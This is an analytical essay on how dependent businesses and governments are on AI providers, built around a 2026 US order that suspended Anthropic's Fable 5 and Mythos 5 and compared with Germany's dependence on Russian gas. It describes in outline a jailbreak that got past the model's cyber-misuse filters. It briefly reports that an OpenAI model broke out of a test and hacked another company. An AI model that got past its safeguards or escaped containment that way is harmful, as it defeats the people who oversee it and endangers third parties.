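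Weekend use is a rough test of whether AI works without human direction. Hospitals, payment systems and power grids run all week, so AI working inside them on its own would be used as much on Sunday as on Tuesday. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) finds that business use of AI falls sharply at weekends, following the same weekly pattern as ordinary corporate card spending, and that the weekend share is not growing. He concludes that people still direct and supervise most business use of AI. His data come from Ramp's customers, which probably include few hospitals and no power grids, so the findings apply more to business in general than to critical services.

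In health care, doctors mostly use AI as a clerical aid. In 2024, Kaiser Permanente, one of the largest American health systems, offered its doctors across 40 hospitals and more than 600 clinics a tool from the start-up Abridge that writes up consultations. If the tool became unavailable, doctors would type their own notes as they did before, and patients would wait longer. The harm would be greater if the hospitals had used the time saved to give each doctor more patients, because doctors would no longer have enough time to write their own notes.

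Financial companies rely on AI more heavily in customer service than in other parts of the business. Klarna's assistant answered questions while other software moved the money, so losing the assistant would have made customers wait for help but would not have disrupted their payments. This kind of use is spreading fast. Customer service and support departments' share of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to departments rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and he suspects chatbots are the reason. A company that also lets its call centre shrink would lose its customer service if the AI became unavailable, and no public statistic would record when it became this dependent.

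Defence comes closest to documented dependence on one frontier provider. Only one model was approved on classified networks, so anything that military staff had built on it could not run on another model there. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's filing names the Pentagon among its risks to investors. But armed forces also plan and fight with many other systems, and the government allowed six months, which suggests that it expected disruption more than paralysis.

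German police and security agencies have brought in software from Palantir, an American company that links and searches large databases. *The path to digital autonomy*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, counts this among the signs that Silicon Valley's power has become a question of European security. Palantir does not develop frontier models, so the case shows state reliance on an American supplier but not on a frontier AI provider. Still, an agency that has reorganised its investigations around one search system would be slow to replace it, and that delay would also benefit the provider of any AI model inside the system.

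All these services have AI deployments, some of them large. On the public evidence, losing any of them would not have stopped a critical service outright in 2026. German households with gas heating were already more dependent than that in 2021, because they could not have heated their flats without gas.

### Decisions that remove alternatives

A few decisions about AI do resemble the popular account of the nuclear phase-out, in which a government closes off its own alternative.

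Bans on Chinese models are the closest match to Germany's reactor closures. Australia barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's services from government devices in February 2025, citing security. As with the reactors, the effect of a ban depends on what the banned option would have supplied. DeepSeek accounted for 1% of business use in Menlo's survey that summer, so such bans removed very little that organisations were using. They may matter more in the future. PitchBook names DeepSeek alongside Meta among the developers whose open-weight models are narrowing the gap with the leaders, and a rule that covers downloaded models as well as the Chinese service would remove a possible fallback. Governments have security reasons for such rules, as Germany had safety reasons for closing reactors. In both cases, the ban does little harm while other suppliers deliver.

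Europe has also lost AI developers, though mostly without a ban. In 2024 Aleph Alpha, the Heidelberg company that many Germans had hoped would compete with OpenAI, stopped trying to build the largest general models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI. Mistral, in Paris, carries on but still trails the American leaders, as Birchall (2026) notes in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*. When a developer leaves frontier work, its researchers find other jobs and its experience of large training runs goes out of date within a few years. The option of returning to that work fades faster than the option of restarting a reactor that has no fuel orders or trained operators.

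Money alone may not bring it back. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, a paper by two Accenture employees writing in a personal capacity, model a country's control over its own AI models as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C}

where x is direct spending on models, a is how well the country turns spending into capacity, and D and C are its strength in data and in computing, each between 0 and 1. The number θ sets how much data and computing reinforce each other. Because D and C multiply, a country with excellent data and almost no computing gets almost nothing from the last term. With θ at 0.5 and D at 0.8, raising C from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts that term from 0.08 to 0.32. The paper derives no such values from evidence, so the formula only illustrates why a country that gives up computing capacity also loses much of the use of its data.

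Procurement rules can narrow or widen the choice of providers. In March 2026 the European Commission proposed minimum quotas for European components in several industries, but left out semiconductors and AI. The Heinrich Böll Foundation blames disagreement among member states. France wanted a strong preference for European products, while the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, resisted a break with American technology. Three months later the Commission went further on cloud services, proposing a Cloud and AI Development Act that would bar Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the most sensitive government contracts and triple the EU's data centre capacity, according to *The E.U. is moving to push U.S. cloud giants out* (Tolomia, 2026).

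The order of those two steps matters. If the capacity comes first, the act gives governments an alternative they lack today. If the exclusion takes effect first, ministries will have to choose among suppliers that together hold about 15% of the market, and may end up depending on one European company with less to offer. Germany made this mistake with energy when it committed to phasing out nuclear power and coal before it had built enough capacity to replace them.

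### Drift

Most dependence on AI providers grows without anyone deciding on it. The same thing happened in cloud computing, where European companies' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Synergy Research Group reports that their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, and American companies took most of the growth. This happened because thousands of buyers each picked the service that worked best for them.

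Singh and Sengupta's model also helps to explain why sensible buyers produce this result. They let a country choose its openness to foreign technology, O, between 0 and 1. Openness brings benefits of g·ln(1 + k·O), which rise more and more slowly, and an exposure cost of p·O. A planner gives the benefits a weight of 1 − α and the exposure a weight of λ. The best choice is the point where a little more openness adds as much benefit as risk:

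O = (1 − α)·g / (λ·p) − 1/k

With illustrative values of g = p = 1, k = 4 and α = 0.5, a planner who sets λ at 1 chooses an openness of 0.25. One who sets λ at 0.5 chooses 0.75, and one who sets it at 0.4 or less opens up completely. A hospital manager choosing software acts like a planner with a very small λ, because the manager counts the risk to that one hospital but not the harm to patients across the country if fifty hospitals lose the same provider on the same day. For the same reason, German gas companies did not build import terminals.

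A country that deliberately chose independence can also lose it gradually. Singh and Sengupta point out that a system may start under national control and then become dependent on foreign suppliers through updates, further training on users' feedback and links to outside services. Each change is minor, and no one has to approve their combined effect.

On the available evidence, bans and forced exits, which remove an option on a known date, account for little of today's dependence. Much more often, dependence grows gradually while governments look on. The Heinrich Böll Foundation argues that Europe's reliance on American technology was "no accident, but the result of decades of political decisions". This is partly right, since governments chose not to favour European suppliers and also chose to leave AI out of the March quotas, which let buyers carry on as before.

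Germany's dependence on gas also grew mainly in this way, and the reactor closures added little to it. When parliament debates a law to close reactors by a set date, opponents can ask what will replace them. Buying one more software licence involves no such debate or date, so the question of a replacement tends to come up only after a shock.

Even a shock may not reduce dependence much. Birchall quotes Marc Warner, the head of the British AI company Faculty, who said after the June 2026 suspension that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously until that weekend. In a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company with an interest in the subject, 43% of organisations still put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty when deciding where to run AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* reports a Commission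 target for European providers to reach 30% of the region's cloud and AI computing market by 2035. Meeting it would leave foreign companies with 70%, the share the three big American providers hold now.

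## Who can cut off an AI service, and what happened when it was done?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter that forced two of the world's most capable AI models offline everywhere in under five hours. The provider, a cloud company, a customer's own superiors and, in principle, the provider's creditors can also interrupt an AI service. But no government had previously forced a frontier model out of general use, so the June 2026 suspension is AI's closest parallel to the gas cut-off.

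### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, which use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, came with filters meant to block people from using it to find or exploit flaws.

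Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested those filters that week. Its researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

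Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. These accounts may be compatible, since hours of persuasion could well have ended in an ultimatum. The main disagreement is over how much the government had told Anthropic about what to fix.

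At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for everyone.

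The government ordered a restriction on foreigners, not a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic could obey only by cutting off Americans as well. A provider that already knew its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and an order that cut off only foreigners would probably meet less resistance in the United States.

### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. According to the government, Anthropic had a grave flaw in a product it had itself called dangerous, and it put sales ahead of safety. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set.

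The government also had older reasons for distrust. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get access to Mythos, which the administration approved. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale, according to *Washington Post* reporting that Herrera and Nolan summarise.

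Anthropic published its first objections that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which defenders do every day. It suspected that no company could make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all of them would halt new releases across the industry. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

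Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in tests as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model released the year before.

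The company ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its product back. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, but she got the report from Anthropic. The government has published no evidence of its own. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reports. When pressed on who did the evaluation, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which, if true, gives the government's case little support.

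The fix can support either side's argument. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and had it working within about two weeks. A source close to the government told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and tried to fix the problem or pause access. But a flaw that one more filter can fix may never have been very dangerous.

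Many observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The administration had been fighting the company over a Pentagon contract since the winter, and the Defence Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, whose chief executive sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month, to limit the release of its next models. A grudge may explain how abruptly officials acted against Anthropic, but it does not explain the request to OpenAI.

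### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Lyon sends a question to Fable 5, the model stays in a data centre and only the answer is sent back. Most lawyers who have written about the order doubt that this counts as an export.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes the two powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country and purpose.

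The biggest difficulty is the department's past position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it concluded that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had the power.

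Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also draws on older software rules. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code, the instructions that programmers write, can count as an export. Giving them object code, the version a computer runs, does not, although a patient expert can reconstruct much of the source from it. The government might reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code an export, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

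Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, makes the strongest case for the government. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might fit that definition. This would justify controlling such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not hold them back, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay objects that the letter did not mention answers and applied the licence requirement to the models themselves.

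A narrower order covering the model's parameters would have had a stronger legal basis, because the parameters are clearly technology. But they never leave the provider's computers, so such an order would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether he had followed the consultation procedure the law requires for interim controls. They also asked whether other models on sale had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said that none needed to. On 23 June a customer, the legal-software company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the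 order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

### The return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that first weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Ten days later, Lutnick sent another letter with a list of organisations that could access Mythos 5 without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

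On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), an independent record of trade measures, gives the same dates, 12 and 30 June.

Some accounts wrongly date Fable 5's return to around 18 June. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) published this date but later corrected it, noting that Anthropic's status page still showed both models as suspended on 22 June. The error may have come from a press conference in Seoul, where an Anthropic executive said he was confident the models would be back within days.

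Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned. The new filter blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after a short period they had to pay extra for it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained its answers were worse than before. The article comes from DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

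### What users lost and where they went

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was suspended, and every other Claude model and those of Anthropic's rivals kept running. The research firm Gartner concluded that this limited the immediate impact on organisations. Forrester's *Total Recall* agreed, but warned that the next suspension might not come so soon after a launch.

The effect depended on how a customer reached the model. Someone who opened a new session in Anthropic's own apps got a default model or Opus 4.8 instead, according to Claude Marketplaces, a community newsletter. Software that requested Fable 5 by name through the API got an error message. If the hospital's letter-writing application had been set up that way, the button would have stopped working even though older Claude models could still have written the letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends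 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's briefing, warns especially about software that adopts the newest model automatically. With such software, a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

The only public figures on where users went come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), posted on a personal website, collected OpenRouter's traffic for June. The table gives each company's share of all tokens users sent. A token is a fragment of a word, and developers pay for models by the token.

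| Week | Anthropic, % | Z.ai (GLM models), % | DeepSeek, % | OpenAI, % | Google, % | Total traffic, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 19.1 | 0 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 24 |
| 9–15 June | 20.7 | 0 | 24.5 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 29 |
| 16–22 June | 17.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 32 |
| 23–29 June | 17.6 | 6.7 | 22.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 32 |

The figures don't establish *Quantitative Analysis*'s conclusion that the Chinese company Z.ai took Anthropic's lost share. Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and it would have attracted users in any case. DeepSeek lost 6.8 percentage points of share over the month, though none of its models had been suspended, while Anthropic lost 1.5. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.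 Most people who lost Fable 5 either stayed with Claude or had been sending too few requests to show up in the figures.

OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, by changing a line of code. OpenAI's share there is 4.5%, although it is one of the two largest suppliers to business, which shows how much OpenRouter differs from an ordinary market.

Even after its return, Fable 5 was a small part of what companies bought from Anthropic. According to the investor Tunguz, who used Ramp's data, it made up 6% of the tokens customers bought and 11% of their spending a month after launch. Its share is unlikely to have been larger in June.

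Some customers claim serious harm. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* reports that Legion told the court every day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations. A company can hardly become as dependent on a model in three days as a factory is on gas, but it may have planned a product that no other model could support. Security teams using Mythos 5 probably lost the most, because by Anthropic's account no other model matched it at finding and exploiting flaws. The exemption of 26 June did not help those in allied countries. Nobody has published a measure of what these teams failed to find without the model.

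If the order had covered every Claude model, it would have affected the programming tools and customer-service software that companies had spent a year or more building. Half of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI would also have had a contract with OpenAI, but they would still have needed to adapt and test their software.

### One customer at a time

The US government had already ended one customer's access a few weeks earlier, without a public order. A source close to Anthropic told *Fortune* that officials had asked the company to withdraw Mythos from a global telecommunications firm, and that it quickly did. The *Washington Post* reported that the administration suspected a South Korean operator on the expanded list of having ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it to China.

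A cut-off like this produces no blog post or lawsuit, and hardly anyone except the customer would notice it, so others may be missing from the public record.

Sanctions can have the same effect on a single person. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Americans who provide services to a sanctioned person risk prosecution. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

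Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Neither side denies that Khan lost the account, but they disagree over who disconnected him. The claim that Microsoft cut off the whole court, which European politicians have often repeated, is wrong.

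No AI model was involved, but an AI provider would be subject to the same law. The Harvard essay notes that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. If Washington wanted to deny a foreign official or ministry the use of a model, sanctions might work better than the export rules it used in June. However, the law behind the sanctions protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

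### The Pentagon's ban

Governments can also forbid their own staff to use a provider that is willing to keep supplying them. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February 2026, after they failed to agree, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models.

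The Pentagon went further and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American business. This required the armed forces to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. *Fable's Return and Fallout* dates the label to February, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, dates it to early March. Kahn's date is probably right because he separates the president's order from the label. February may be when Hegseth announced that the label was coming.

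The ban resembles the embargo on Russian gas that Moll and colleagues think Germany could have survived in April 2022, since in both cases the buyer chooses to stop buying. The Pentagon went ahead although Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks, and the six months the president allowed gave it time to find another. Contractors had to remove Claude from their Pentagon work even though they had no part in the dispute.

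In June, Lutnick allowed a group of organisations, including federal agencies, to use Mythos 5, four months after Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic is contesting the label in court, and Rozenshtein calls it legally dubious. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

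### When the provider decides

Providers restrict AI services more often than governments do. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public in April because it judged the model too dangerous, and it blocked users in countries that the US government regards as adversaries before the government required it to. Neither decision took away a service that a customer already had, so neither disrupted existing work.

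An AI provider can cut off users by withdrawing an existing model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, expecting users to prefer the newer model. Many protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. GPT-4o remained available through the API, so companies that had built software on it had more time to switch than people who used it in ChatGPT.

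A provider can also make a model worse without telling customers. Fortune (2026) reports that when Fable 5 first went on sale, Anthropic had covertly limited its usefulness for AI research, and the model gave poorer answers about how to build powerful AI. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. Customers who see an error when a service stops can switch to another, but they may go on trusting a service whose answers get worse, and no backup system would start up because nothing appears to have failed.

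### Faults and bankruptcies

Technical failures are the most common interruptions and usually the shortest. In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other while updating the internet addresses of a widely used database. The fault spread to more than 100 other Amazon services, and full recovery took hours, according to Forrester's *Incident Management Has Outgrown Its Playbook* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, also went down because it ran on Amazon's computers, although its own software had not failed.

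Forrester finds the same pattern in a 2024 failure at the American phone company AT&T, when one wrongly configured piece of equipment took the wireless network down within three minutes. Engineers undid the mistake long before service returned, which took hours. The engineers, the company and its customers all wanted service restored. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic could have switched Fable 5 back on in minutes, but its customers had to wait 18 days until permission came.

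A provider might also run out of money. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) count this among the threats to supply. They argue that nothing stops a competitor from overtaking any of the frontier laboratories, and that most of these laboratories carry more debt relative to their income than almost any other industry would tolerate. Anthropic, for example, has committed at least $475 billion to cloud companies.

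No frontier provider has gone bankrupt. The nearest example is Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed London company that used AI to make apps for businesses. In May 2025 it announced that it was entering insolvency after a lender had seized most of its cash. The failure of a large AI lab would probably go differently, because its models would still be valuable and a cloud company or competitor could buy them and keep them running. Customers would then be more likely to face higher prices and fewer models to choose from than a sudden loss of service. Uniper, the German gas importer, kept delivering gas while it was failing because the state took it over.

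### What US review of new models now requires

No US law requires developers to get federal approval before releasing a model. An executive order signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, asks them to cooperate voluntarily. They can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who get it early. The order also told agencies to set up a formal process by August for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks.

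Companies' cooperation has been less voluntary since the June suspension. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order. One person told Axios that the result was effectively a licensing system.

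OpenAI was the first to release a model under these conditions. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request and called this a short-term step. General release followed in July. Existing customers could still use their older models, but they had to wait for the new ones while selected competitors were already using them.

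When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards. It also committed to reporting serious jailbreaks and setting aside computing power for government testing. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited similar commitments, including one to report malicious activity. Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a jailbreak is, though the scale does not bind the government. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would have scored very low on the first measure.

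Congress could give the process a firmer legal basis, but the bills so far would mainly give the government more power. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the legal question in Commerce's favour. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company. Lieu had signed the June letter asking Lutnick to justify switching off Fable 5.

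Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a control specifying the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern, so that buyers could at least see whether a model they were considering came close. The executive order covers the weeks before a release and offers little to a hospital or ministry that already uses the model. Commerce can still send another letter that takes effect the same afternoon, and it does not have to give the provider's customers notice or an explanation.

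## How does losing an AI service differ from losing gas?

Gazprom took more than a year to cut Germany off, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in one evening. On speed alone, AI is more dangerous to depend on. But anyone who lost Fable 5 could send the same request to another model that night, while German importers could not replace Russian gas so easily.

### Speed, replacement and storage

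During Gazprom's prolonged restriction of gas supplies, buyers could see trouble coming in the rising price. In June 2026, Anthropic's status page showed no sign of the shutdown until about three and a half hours after the Commerce Department's letter, according to DEV Community (2026), a site where programmers share advice. Customers who relied on that page had little more than an hour before both models were unavailable everywhere.

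Such a short warning makes dependence on AI riskier, because substitution gets easier with time. AI use also has no seasonal lull like the summer drop in gas demand, which lets gas users prepare for the next winter. The letter happened to arrive on a Friday evening, which gave many firms a weekend to adjust, whereas on a Tuesday morning the same software would have been in full use.

AI services can also come back quickly, which makes depending on them safer. Explosions wrecked Nord Stream 1, while Anthropic had nothing to repair and restored Fable 5 within a day of getting permission. But customers who expect a quick return may put off switching. DEV Community told its readers to treat any promised return time as speculation and to remove Fable 5 from their software's default settings.

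AI's clearest advantage over gas is that a lost service is easier to replace. Germany had to find gas elsewhere and get it into the country, and its first floating terminal for liquefied gas opened only in December 2022, ten months after the invasion. An AI customer can redirect its software's requests to another model in minutes, though a careful customer will spend much longer checking the new model's answers. The nearest substitute in June was Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* (2026) noted two days later.

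Gas is easier to store than the output of an AI service. Germany can store roughly a quarter of the gas it uses in a year, which gave it a buffer in the winter of 2022. A hospital can save a model's answers to routine questions, but it cannot produce discharge letters in advance for patients who have not yet arrived. Unless the hospital has prepared a substitute, losing the service disrupts its work immediately.

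Unlike a gas reserve, a downloaded AI model does not run out with use. But running a large one takes many AI chips. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, so loading one copy takes at least 14 AI chips that hold 200 gigabytes each. Dubach puts the European Union's share of the world's measured AI computing power at 4.8%, against 74.5% for the United States and 14.1% for China. Europeans could therefore download many models but could not run many of them at once on computers in Europe.

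### What the customer receives and what it hands over

Apart from some variation in heating value, Norwegian gas burns like Russian gas, so a household does not need to test its boiler when the importer changes supplier. AI is riskier to replace because models differ in ways that an average score can hide. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored several models on 62 tasks by how far their answers strayed, with lower scores being better. Claude and Gemini, Google's model, came first and second with nearly the same average, 47.0% and 49.4%, but there was almost no relationship between which tasks each did badly on. A ministry that moved from one to the other would get about the same number of poor answers but on different tasks, so its staff would be checking the wrong answers.

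An AI service can also change while the customer keeps using it. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure sometimes made Claude's answers worse. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's later explanation, in which it denied ever lowering quality to cope with heavy demand. Users noticed the problem before Anthropic explained it, but they could not have known whether the cause was a fault, a deliberate change or their own instructions. Gas customers who lose part of their supply can at least see the pressure fall, so AI is the riskier dependence in this respect too.

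An AI provider also receives its customers' data. Gazprom learned little about German families beyond how much gas the whole country burned, whereas a hospital's AI provider receives doctors' notes. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which acknowledges that the policy caused real problems with customers. Under such a rule, a hospital that sent 400 consultations a day would have 12,000 stored with the provider when the service stopped. A gas supplier loses its hold over a customer who finds other gas, but an AI provider, or a government with authority over it, might still have a customer's records after the customer switches. That makes dependence on AI riskier, most of all for ministries and armed forces.

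### When every user makes the same mistake

Gas users usually notice when something goes wrong with their supply. An AI model can give a wrong answer that looks right, and it will tend to give the same one to everybody who asks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the formal version of this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that when several institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. The institutions then lose the benefit of having several decision-makers.

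An AI service can cause harm without being cut off, and the gas trade has no real equivalent. Suppose fifty hospitals use one model to rank incoming patients by urgency, each sees 100 patients a day, and the model ranks one patient in 500 wrongly because of an unusual combination of symptoms. Each hospital sees such a patient about once every five days and may put the mistake down to chance, but across all fifty the model ranks ten patients a day wrongly. Fifty triage nurses would also make mistakes, but different ones, and a colleague might catch them.

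A second provider is only a partial safeguard against such mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, though with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The rate was 7.9% on programming tasks and 12.7% on graduate-level science questions when the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. A customer who chooses among the models' answers, by vote or any other rule, will still get these questions wrong.

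Researchers usually report how strongly the errors of two models correlate, on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for always erring together. Chen proves that this number is not enough to determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, three models could each get half the questions wrong, with any two wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as chance would predict. If there are four equally common types of question, all three models might fail on one type and a different single model on each of the others. The three then fail together 25% of the time. Alternatively, no model might fail on one type and a different pair on each of the others, in which case all three never fail together. In Chen's data, the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual rate.

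Two other recent studies find the same clustering, though they measure different things.

| Study | What the models did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) | Multiple-choice questions on law | Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) | Rough estimates of quantities | Errors of different small models correlated at 0.59 |

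In the Colombian study, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a user without the answer key could not tell which. The estimation study shows how little extra models add. Thirty models with a correlation of 0.59 are equivalent to about 1.65 independent opinions under the usual formula, N / (1 + (N − 1)·r), where N is the number of models and r is the correlation.

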